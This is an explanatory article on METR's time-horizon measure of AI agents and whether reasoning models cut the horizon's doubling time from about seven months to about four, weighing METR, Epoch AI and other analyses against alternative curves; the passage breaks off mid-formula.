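# Did AI agent time horizons begin doubling every four months with the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025?

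## How time horizons and doubling times are measured

The time horizon of an AI agent measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, expressed in human working time. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it run commands on a computer, read the results and continue until it submits an answer. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since plotted it against models' release dates. The first version of that chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, and fits to only the models released since then give doubling times of three to four months. The faster growth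 roughly coincides with the arrival of "reasoning models", so the two may be connected.

### From tasks to a horizon

METR measures task length because, according to its announcement *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seem to have the skill and knowledge for each step of a job but fail to string many steps together.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper behind the announcement. METR now calls this collection TH1. Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps of software work, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, which takes about three seconds. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a set of problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person one minute, repairing the input files of a molecular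 simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. The remaining seven are open-ended machine learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, each taking about eight hours. A program scores every task without a human judge.

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the HCAST tasks, with bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (an average taken on the logarithms, so that one very slow person does not dominate). METR's own staff timed the tiny tasks, and the research problems count as eight hours by design. Where nobody had produced a usable time, a researcher estimated one. METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January 2026 and named it TH1.1. In an independent statistical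 reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 29% of these tasks as having an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, because a language model can behave differently on each run. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent must reach a threshold that METR set from human performance to succeed.

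The last step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures. For a task of human length t, the chance that the agent succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values are those that make the observed results most probable. Each task in a large family of similar ones gets less weight, so that ten crossword puzzles do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The same curve gives the time horizon at any other reliability level. The 80% time horizon, for instance, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), according to a March 2026 research note from METR.

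For example, Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025. These figures imply a β very close to 1, at which the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). The curve therefore gives the model a 94% chance of completing a four-minute task, 50% at 59 minutes, 20% at four hours and 11% at eight hours. Real success rates do not follow the curve exactly, and the mismatch matters most for agents whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the collection.

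### What the number leaves out

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR warns against the second reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its estimates. Agents typically take a fraction of the human time on the tasks they complete, and an agent could also run all night without making progress. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task.

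The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon partly reflects which tasks suit the agent, and only partly luck on a given run. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded on every attempt at around a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measure also compares agents with human newcomers. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Nearly all the tasks are software, machine learning or cybersecurity work with a checkable answer, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon on them could have a much shorter one in other kinds of work.

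### From horizons to a doubling time

Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating time horizons. METR estimates each agent's horizon from that agent's results alone and uses the date only when it draws the chart. The steady growth is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

METR estimates the growth rate from frontier models, meaning those whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model when they were released. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' horizons against their release dates. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, in which the horizon multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. With base-2 logarithms and dates measured in months, the slope is the number of doublings per month, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in months.

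A doubling time can be calculated from just two models, but the result is unreliable because it depends on which two are chosen. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had one of 39 minutes. That is 2.2 doublings in 13 months, or one every six months. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of 59 minutes. That is one doubling every three and a half months, even though the two periods mostly overlap. Fitting a line to all the points makes the estimate less sensitive to the endpoints, but doesn't remove the problem when there are few points.

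Doubling times understate how different two trends are, because growth compounds. If the doubling time is D months, the horizon multiplies by 2^(12/D) each year:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.5 months | about 11 times | about 116 times |

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, describes the claimed speedup as a rise in the annual growth of time horizons from about 3-fold before 2024 to about 10-fold since.

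The doubling time is also more robust than the individual horizons. If METR's contractors were slow and every task really takes half as long as recorded, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would not change. Similarly, if METR happened to pick easy tasks, all the agents would look better together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time, however. For example, if METR's better contractors took on the harder tasks, the longest tasks would really be longer than recorded. ErnestScribbler did not have the data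 to test for this.

### The seven-month baseline

The original fit covers 11 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could handle some tasks that required writing a few words, but failed everything longer than a minute. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, or growth of 2.8 to 4.4 times a year. The 80% horizon was shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 213 days. An exponential fitted very well (an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit), while straight-line and hyperbolic growth fitted badly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added models from the following months and lowered the estimate for the whole period since 2019 to 196 days, with both the old and the new task collections. METR still rounds this to seven months.

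Recent models seem to depart from this long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above it, by a margin they called hard to distinguish from noise.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or acts. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, then the full o1 in December 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's reasoning models began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later included Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In January 2026, METR estimated horizons of about two hours for o3, about three and a half for GPT-5 and a little over five for Claude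 Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, but it is very rough. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Two kinds of training matter for the argument about causes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when an automatic check, such as a unit test on code, confirms its answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, names programming and mathematics as natural targets for reinforcement learning because a machine can easily verify answers there. Agentic training is reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, in which the model uses tools and sees the results before deciding what to do next. The two overlap a good deal in practice, since a coding agent that works for an hour can still earn its reward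 from a unit test at the end.

### The question in exact form

The old trend can be written as log₂ h = a + b·d, where h is the time horizon, d is the release date in months and b is one doubling per seven months. The claim is that this trend broke at some date near the release of o1-preview, when b rose to about one doubling per four months, and that b has stayed there. The date matters because a fit to "models since 2024" also includes GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out before any reasoning model. A steep slope over that period therefore does not by itself show that reasoning models began the faster growth.

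Recent points can lie above the old line for other reasons. The line may have jumped once, with a increasing and b staying the same, as would happen if a new training method gave every later model the same fixed advantage. The curve may instead bend steadily as b gradually rises, in which case there was no turning point in 2024 and the doubling time should keep shrinking. Or a few models may have scored high by chance or because they happened to suit METR's tasks, in which case later models should fall back towards the line.

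These possibilities are hard to tell apart early on. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, the frontier would grow 8-fold in a year instead of 3.3-fold, which would put it only about 2.4 times above the old trend. METR says the confidence interval on a single model's horizon often reaches a factor of two in each direction, and a one-off jump of 2.4 times would put that year's last model in the same place. After two years, the gap would be about six times if the doubling time had fallen and still 2.4 times if there had been a one-off jump, and it could have closed if it was only scatter.

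## The case that reasoning models began a faster trend

People who hold this view think the seven-month doubling time applied to an earlier kind of language model, and that reasoning models started from a higher level and have improved two or three times as fast ever since. Epoch AI comes closest to stating this outright. In its April 2026 report, it found a clear acceleration on several measures, "seemingly corresponding with the release of reasoning models in 2024". METR has been more guarded, but its estimate of the long-run doubling time has fallen as it has added newer models.

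### METR's estimates from March 2025 to January 2026

In METR's first paper on time horizons, later retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wrote that growth since 2024 "may be faster than the long-term trend". They saw agentic training as a possible cause and thought it would probably raise the growth rate, since it may lengthen horizons more per unit of computation than the initial training on text. They also allowed that it might give a one-time boost.

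METR's researchers had little confidence in the steeper slope because it was based on only six models from 2024 and 2025, but it moved their forecast much earlier. If the whole-period trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around late 2029. On the 2024–2025 trend, agents had a 50% chance of reaching it in 2027 or early 2028.

The paper also contains a small piece of evidence that reasoning models fail differently. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 according to the type of failure. Twelve of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of o1's. Longer tasks give a model more chances to get stuck, so being able to change course after a mistake should help most on those tasks. But o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-4.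 The two sets are also difficult to compare because o1's failures came on harder tasks.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, were the first test of whether the faster trend would continue. METR added both to its chart the same day. According to Epoch AI's record of METR's results, o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes and o4-mini had one of 77 minutes. If the horizon had kept doubling every 212 days from o1's 39 minutes, it would have reached only about 58 minutes by then, and o1 was already above the 212-day trend line.

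In a revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend with p = 0.006. If the trend had not changed, a model would fall that far from it roughly six times in a thousand. The result also held under other methods, such as giving partial credit instead of scoring each attempt as a success or a failure. But it concerns the time horizon of only one model, and a one-off jump could produce it as easily as a faster trend.

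METR continued to describe the evidence both ways. In its progress report for June to August, METR (2025) wrote that autonomous capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend". In January 2026, METR still called the growth it had measured during 2025 consistent with the historical rate. But the same post, which introduced the larger TH1.1 task collection, also gave much shorter doubling times for recent models alone. The table compares these with the earlier estimates, and its growth column converts each doubling time to a yearly multiple.

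| Published | Tasks | Models in the fit | Doubling time (days) | Published interval (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1 | Since 2019 | 212 | 171–249 | 3.3 times |
| Revised paper, with o3 | TH1 | Since 2019 | 207 | 166–240 | 3.4 times |
| Revised paper, with o3 | TH1 | From 2024 | 143 | none | 5.9 times |
| January 2026 | TH1 | Since 2019 | 196 | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
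| January 2026 | TH1.1 | Since 2019 | 196 | none | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | TH1 | Since 2023 | 165 | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 | none | 10 times |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 | none | 17 times |

With both task collections, TH1 and TH1.1, the doubling time is shorter when the fit starts later. The slope since 2024 is 1.8 times the whole-period slope with TH1 and 2.2 times with TH1.1. The change from the earlier trend is larger than these ratios, because the whole-period fit also includes the recent models.

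Noise could explain some of these rows better than others. With TH1.1, the interval for models since 2023 ends at 161 days, well below the old doubling time of 196 days. With TH1, it extends to 211 days, so the old rate remains possible. METR published no interval for models since 2024, the period that matters most to the argument. The intervals account for variation in the tasks and attempts sampled but not in the models included, and the steepest slopes are based on few models. The drop from 109 to 89 days comes from the change of tasks and from which models METR retested, not from any new release.

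METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the whole-period figure for TH1.1 uses their old horizons. The combined points fit a straight line slightly worse than the TH1 points do. An upward bend in the trend would have this effect, but the difference is small. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are not its latest.

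### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves, each fitted only to older models, predict the scores of newer ones. An analyst who instead chooses where a fit begins can often find a date that makes the slope look steep. A more flexible curve can match past data better than a straight line simply because it is flexible, but flexibility alone gives it no advantage on later data, where a spurious bend makes its predictions worse.

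Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures of capability. The first was METR's 50% time horizon with the TH1.1 tasks, on a log scale. The second was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, with data going back to March 2022. Epoch AI built the other two for the study. One is a maths index that combines results from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME (an American school competition) with further results from MathArena. The other uses WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

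Epoch AI put every model in the maths index on one scale by fitting the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. It estimated each question's difficulty from the models' right and wrong answers, whereas METR uses the time humans take to complete a task. Epoch AI then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the ECI.

The rhythm of releases can distort a slope as well, since more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways:

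- only models that set a record on release
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that climbs gradually from one record to the next, which removes the distortion

Its main conclusions were the same with all four.

The eight curves range from no acceleration to the most extreme kind. In the table, t is the time since the first model and y is the score, which for METR's data is the logarithm of the time horizon.

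| Curve | Form | Meaning for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The doubling time never changes |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two doubling times, possibly with a jump between them |
| Line with an optional break | One straight line, or two that meet at a date the data select | The doubling time may change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The doubling time shrinks, but ever more slowly |
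| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The growth rate rises at a pace that p sets |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI first fitted the curves to METR's horizons for models released up to January 2024, then predicted the horizons of later models and recorded the errors. It added the later models one at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each. It measured the errors over several forecast lengths, from the next release alone to everything within a year. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves on the following six months, so that it couldn't pick whichever length gave the most striking answer.

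A single unusual model could still have determined which curve won, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out each observation in turn or, for the daily series, each successive tenth of the record. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this method as an approximate guide to which curves are close, not a formal statistical test.

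Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's horizons and the maths index. The line for reasoning models starts higher than the line for the others and rises roughly two to three times as steeply. If non-reasoning models' horizons doubled every seven months, reasoning models' horizons would double every 2.3 to 3.5 months. A single straight line predicted best only on WeirdML.

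This result supports the reasoning-model view in a way that METR's windows cannot, because it splits models by type as well as by release date. Companies kept releasing non-reasoning models for months after o1-preview, so the two lines overlap in time. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 141.8 on the ECI, and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6.

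Those scores come from Epoch AI's update, which refitted the two lines with ECI data from September 2026. It found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year with reasoning models and by 6 points a year with non-reasoning ones. On the fitted lines, reasoning models began nearly five points ahead in September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The difference in slope soon mattered more than this initial jump. If the slower line had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144, whereas the best reasoning model released by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5.

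However, progress was very uneven over the period the slower line covers. The best non-reasoning score hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by plus or minus four or five points, so the flat stretch may be partly measurement error. Still, non-reasoning models seem to have been improving quickly by the time reasoning models appeared. That weakens the claim that the slope changed with reasoning models, though it doesn't weaken the evidence for the jump.

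Epoch AI does not claim to know the new rate, since on any one measure several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well, and they imply different speeds. It also warns that "reasoning model" is not a clean category, because within the same few months companies used more reinforcement learning, let models spend more computation on each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning. The study's evidence against one straight line is therefore much stronger than its evidence for the split over a smoothly accelerating curve, and it does not single out a doubling time of four months.

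### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

An earlier analysis had already found a similar change of pace without using METR's tasks to find it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI and used it to look for accelerations. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero on them and later ones get almost everything right. Ho and colleagues got around this by estimating the models and the benchmarks together. In their formula, a model's score on a benchmark is

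score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. As with METR's horizons, release dates play no part in the estimates.

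Ho and colleagues then fitted a line with one break to the frontier models' scores, estimating the date of the break from the data. The best-fitting date was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year after it. The ratio of these rates was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration.

The units mean little on their own, but the team also related them to time horizons. For models with both measurements, capability predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85), and each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. With that conversion, 0.352 units a year corresponds to a doubling every 6.4 months, and 0.689 units a year to one every 3.3 months. These are close to METR's figures for the whole period and for models since 2024, respectively. The conversion comes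 from METR's data, which accounts for some of this agreement. The date of the break and the near-doubling of the pace come from the benchmark scores alone, so they don't depend on the conversion.

The ratio of 1.95 narrowly misses the threshold, but it is weak evidence by itself because the method raises many false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated histories of AI progress. When progress doubled in speed across all models, with moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. When the speed had not changed, it still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm.

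Epoch AI returned to the question with ECI data up to December 2025. Using the 17 models that had set a record, it placed the break on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for that ratio. The line with a break beat a straight line in 80% or 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra parameters. These figures make some speedup likely, but its size is very uncertain. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a seven-month doubling time could have fallen to anywhere between 5.4 and 2.3 months.

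In that analysis, Epoch AI did not compare the broken line with a smooth exponential, though its later eight-curve study did. It also looked for a break in METR's horizons and found one in October 2024, with an acceleration of 40%. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, not four. The METR break comes one month after o1-preview's release, whereas the ECI break comes five months before that release.

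A forecasting exercise by Ho and colleagues points more directly to reasoning models. They extended the capability trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, including o1, o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the team deliberately started the forecast at the worst moment, just as reasoning models were being introduced, so the result is more an illustration of the speedup than a test of it.

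### How independent the results are

All these analyses except the one on WeirdML find faster progress, with slopes 1.4 to 3 times that of the earlier or slower trend. The two dates they give for a break in the trend are six months apart. However, the analyses are not fully independent of one another.

The ECI is a separate measurement from METR's horizons because it pools results from dozens of benchmarks and does not use human working times. A quirk in METR's tasks or timings would not show up in the ECI, so the agreement between the two makes it unlikely that such a quirk explains the whole speedup.

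The other results overlap heavily. The break that Ho and colleagues found, the break in the December 2025 data and the ECI part of the eight-curve study all use the same scoring method and largely the same scores, so they amount to one piece of evidence that Epoch AI's researchers have examined in three ways. The maths index also overlaps with the ECI, because both include FrontierMath results. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and maths, which companies have targeted in training.

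The two measures also overlap in the models they cover, since OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 set records on both METR's chart and the ECI. A second measure reduces the error in estimating how capable o3 is, but it cannot show whether o3 was typical of what companies would later produce. If a few unusually strong releases happened to fall close together in 2025, they would steepen the line on both measures.

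## The case for a single trend, a temporary burst or another curve

A run of strong releases can produce a steep line without a lasting change of pace. Alternatively, growth may have sped up temporarily and be due to slow again, it may have been speeding up gradually all along, or it may be approaching a ceiling. People who hold these views mostly accept METR's measurements but disagree about which curve to draw through them, and so about what to expect from models released after 2025.

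### One exponential with scatter

On the simplest view, horizons have doubled every six or seven months since 2019, and the models of 2025 were above the trend by chance. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, came close to this position in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. He put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress in 2025 was therefore about 50% faster than the long-run rate, a difference Greenblatt described as somewhat faster but not much faster.

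Greenblatt had thought a big scale-up of reinforcement learning might produce a horizon of eight hours by that point. The scale-up happened, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt also thought the data were consistent with a one-off jump at o3, followed by growth nearer the old rate. In METR's figures at the time, the horizon doubled every 108 days from o1 (December 2024) to o3, but only every 191 days from o3 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The overall rate from o1 to GPT-5 was one doubling every 135 days. Rates based on two models are unreliable, but in August 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that the fast stretch had already ended. Greenblatt expected doublings of around 170 days for the next two years, which would bring the horizon to two working weeks around the start of 2028.

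METR's whole-period fit supports this view, since its doubling time stayed at 196 days after the tasks were revised in January 2026. In a note published by METR (2026) that month, one of the original paper's main authors stood by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. According to the note, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out. A seven-month doubling time would have given 2.4-fold growth, so frontier horizons were about 2.5 times as long as that trend predicted. That gap is not much larger than the usual uncertainty in a single model's horizon, so one model that scored high by chance at the end of the period could account for most of it. Chance is a slightly weaker explanation than this suggests, because METR's errors are partly shared between models, which makes comparisons between them more precise.

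The estimated doubling time for the whole period has also kept falling since METR's first figure of 212 days. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter that follows METR's results, puts it at 183 days with the models of February 2026 included. If the true rate were constant, new models should lengthen the estimate about as often as they shorten it. But 183 days is still within METR's original interval, so the decline is only weak evidence against a constant rate.

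Cotra calculated that if time horizons kept growing at the rate of the single 2019–2025 trend, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's roughly five hours, the frontier horizon would be somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026.

### A temporary burst

The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the faster growth as real but temporary. It predicts that growth will slow during 2026 and be back to seven-month doublings in 2027.

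The argument rests on how companies divide their computing power. Reinforcement learning began as a very small part of the cost of training, so companies could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. If it takes up 1% of the training budget, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. If it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power, and the extra speed disappears.

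According to the post, two fast years would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, there are 24/3.5, or about 6.9, doublings in two years. With seven months there are 24/7, or about 3.4. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore

2^(24/3.5) / 2^(24/7) = 2^(24/7) ≈ 10.8

The fast rate is exactly twice the slow one, so a two-year burst adds as many extra doublings as the old trend would have produced in those two years. The burst therefore brings progress forward by two years.

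This lead would be permanent, so a temporary burst can have large effects even if the long-run rate never changes. After the slowdown, the frontier would run parallel to the old line on a log scale, at about 11 times its level. If growth slowed evenly over 2026 instead of all at once, the lead would grow to about 20 times before leveling off.

The post also compares growth in time horizons with growth in training compute. Companies' training compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons. During the burst, horizons grew tenfold a year without a matching increase in compute, so companies had found a way to improve their models with relatively little extra compute. That weakens the case for expecting a slowdown, since they may find another. The post's best guess is still a slowdown, but it allows that growth could speed up instead, for example through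 better tools or models that keep learning after training.

The argument is also imprecise about timing, since the return to a seven-month doubling time could come in either 2026 or 2027. Faster doubling in 2026 would therefore not refute it, though faster doubling in 2027 would count heavily against it.

### A curve that keeps bending upwards

Growth may also have been accelerating all along, with no special change in 2024. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, draws on the idea that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. In *Timelines Forecast*, the analysis behind the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started from a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent trends. They gave a 40–45% chance to accelerating growth, 45–50% to a constant doubling time and 10% to slowing growth.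 In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

This differs from a switch between two rates, although the two patterns can look the same for years. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the doubling time drops from seven months to four and stays there, and if it starts at seven months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

| Doubling | Switch between two rates | Each doubling 10% shorter |
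|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.2 |

Over doublings four to eight, the average is 4.0 months in one column and 4.2 in the other. An analyst who fitted a straight line to those models alone would report a doubling time of about four months in both cases. The two cases differ in what happens next and in the cause. A switch means that something new arrived at a particular date, whereas a shrinking doubling time means that the pace depends on how long the horizon already is, and reasoning models just happened to be around when the horizon reached an hour.

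A doubling time that keeps shrinking also leads to an infinite horizon at a finite date. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

months, which never exceeds 10D. Starting from 4.5 months in March 2025, the horizon would become infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. Written as a function of time, the horizon is proportional to (1 − t/T)^(−6.6), where T is that final date. A plain hyperbola has an exponent of −1 instead of −6.6, and stays flat for much longer before it shoots up. METR's finding that a hyperbola fits badly therefore tells against this gentler curve much less than it might seem to.

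In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland gives two reasons to expect growth to accelerate. First, AI systems should eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. No task would then be long enough to bring their success rate down to 50%, so their time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. Second, he thinks longer tasks require fewer new skills. An agent moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks has to learn many separate skills, but one that can manage a 100-year project already has nearly all the planning and error-correction skills it needs for a 500-year one. Lifland now gives accelerating growth a 90% chance.

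That figure refers to growth per unit of effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. The trend over calendar time could be different. The AI Futures Project's later forecast, *AI Futures Model* (2025), lists limits on chips, investment, recruitment and energy that could slow growth, and automation of AI research that could speed it up. If spending slowed enough, doublings could take longer even if each needed less additional compute than the last.

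Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, questioned whether outperforming people would make the measured horizon infinite, because METR times only successful human attempts. If one person in 10,000 can do a kind of task in an hour, and an agent succeeds 30% of the time, the agent is far better than people at the task, but its 50% horizon on such tasks is still below an hour. Lifland agreed that the definitions produce odd results, and preferred to assume that the human always finishes eventually.

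There is little evidence for this curve in the data yet. Lifland would expect success rates to fall less steeply with task length as agents improve, and says this may not be happening yet. Lifland gives past data limited weight, because the belief in eventual acceleration doesn't depend on that data. METR's January note accepts that the argument for eventual acceleration is good, but says the forecast is extremely sensitive to the strength of the acceleration. Changing that one parameter moves the forecast date for AI fully automating coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

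GPT-5, an early test, fell well short of the accelerating line on *AI 2027*'s chart but only a little short of Lifland and Jurkovic's central values. When it came out, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for o3. Another LessWrong user replied that the charted line reached four hours by the end of the year. Lifland and Jurkovic's central values imply a slower path, from 15 minutes in March 2025 to about 33 minutes in August.

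### An S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as they support exponential growth. They used METR's results on the original 170 tasks for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their simplest curve is

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is a ceiling. Such a curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at an inflection point halfway to the ceiling, and then flattens. METR had tried a curve of this kind and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one that had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

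Which curve fits best depends largely on how an analyst measures the error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for a model with a two-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so missing by a factor of two at five minutes counts for almost nothing, and the half-dozen models from o1 onwards determine nearly the whole curve. Those models' horizons rose from 39 minutes to 173 in just under a year at a fairly even pace, which looks like the straight middle of an S when plotted in minutes.

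The curve is at half its maximum at its inflection point, and the best horizon in June 2025 lay between o3's hour and a half and GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be low, somewhere between three and four and a half hours. In December 2025, two months before the paper, METR published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model missing from the paper's data. That estimate is above the ceiling, which counts against the curve, but it was very uncertain, with an interval that began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so it did not rule the curve out.

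Their second model is more interesting because it gives reasoning its own role:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d) · k)

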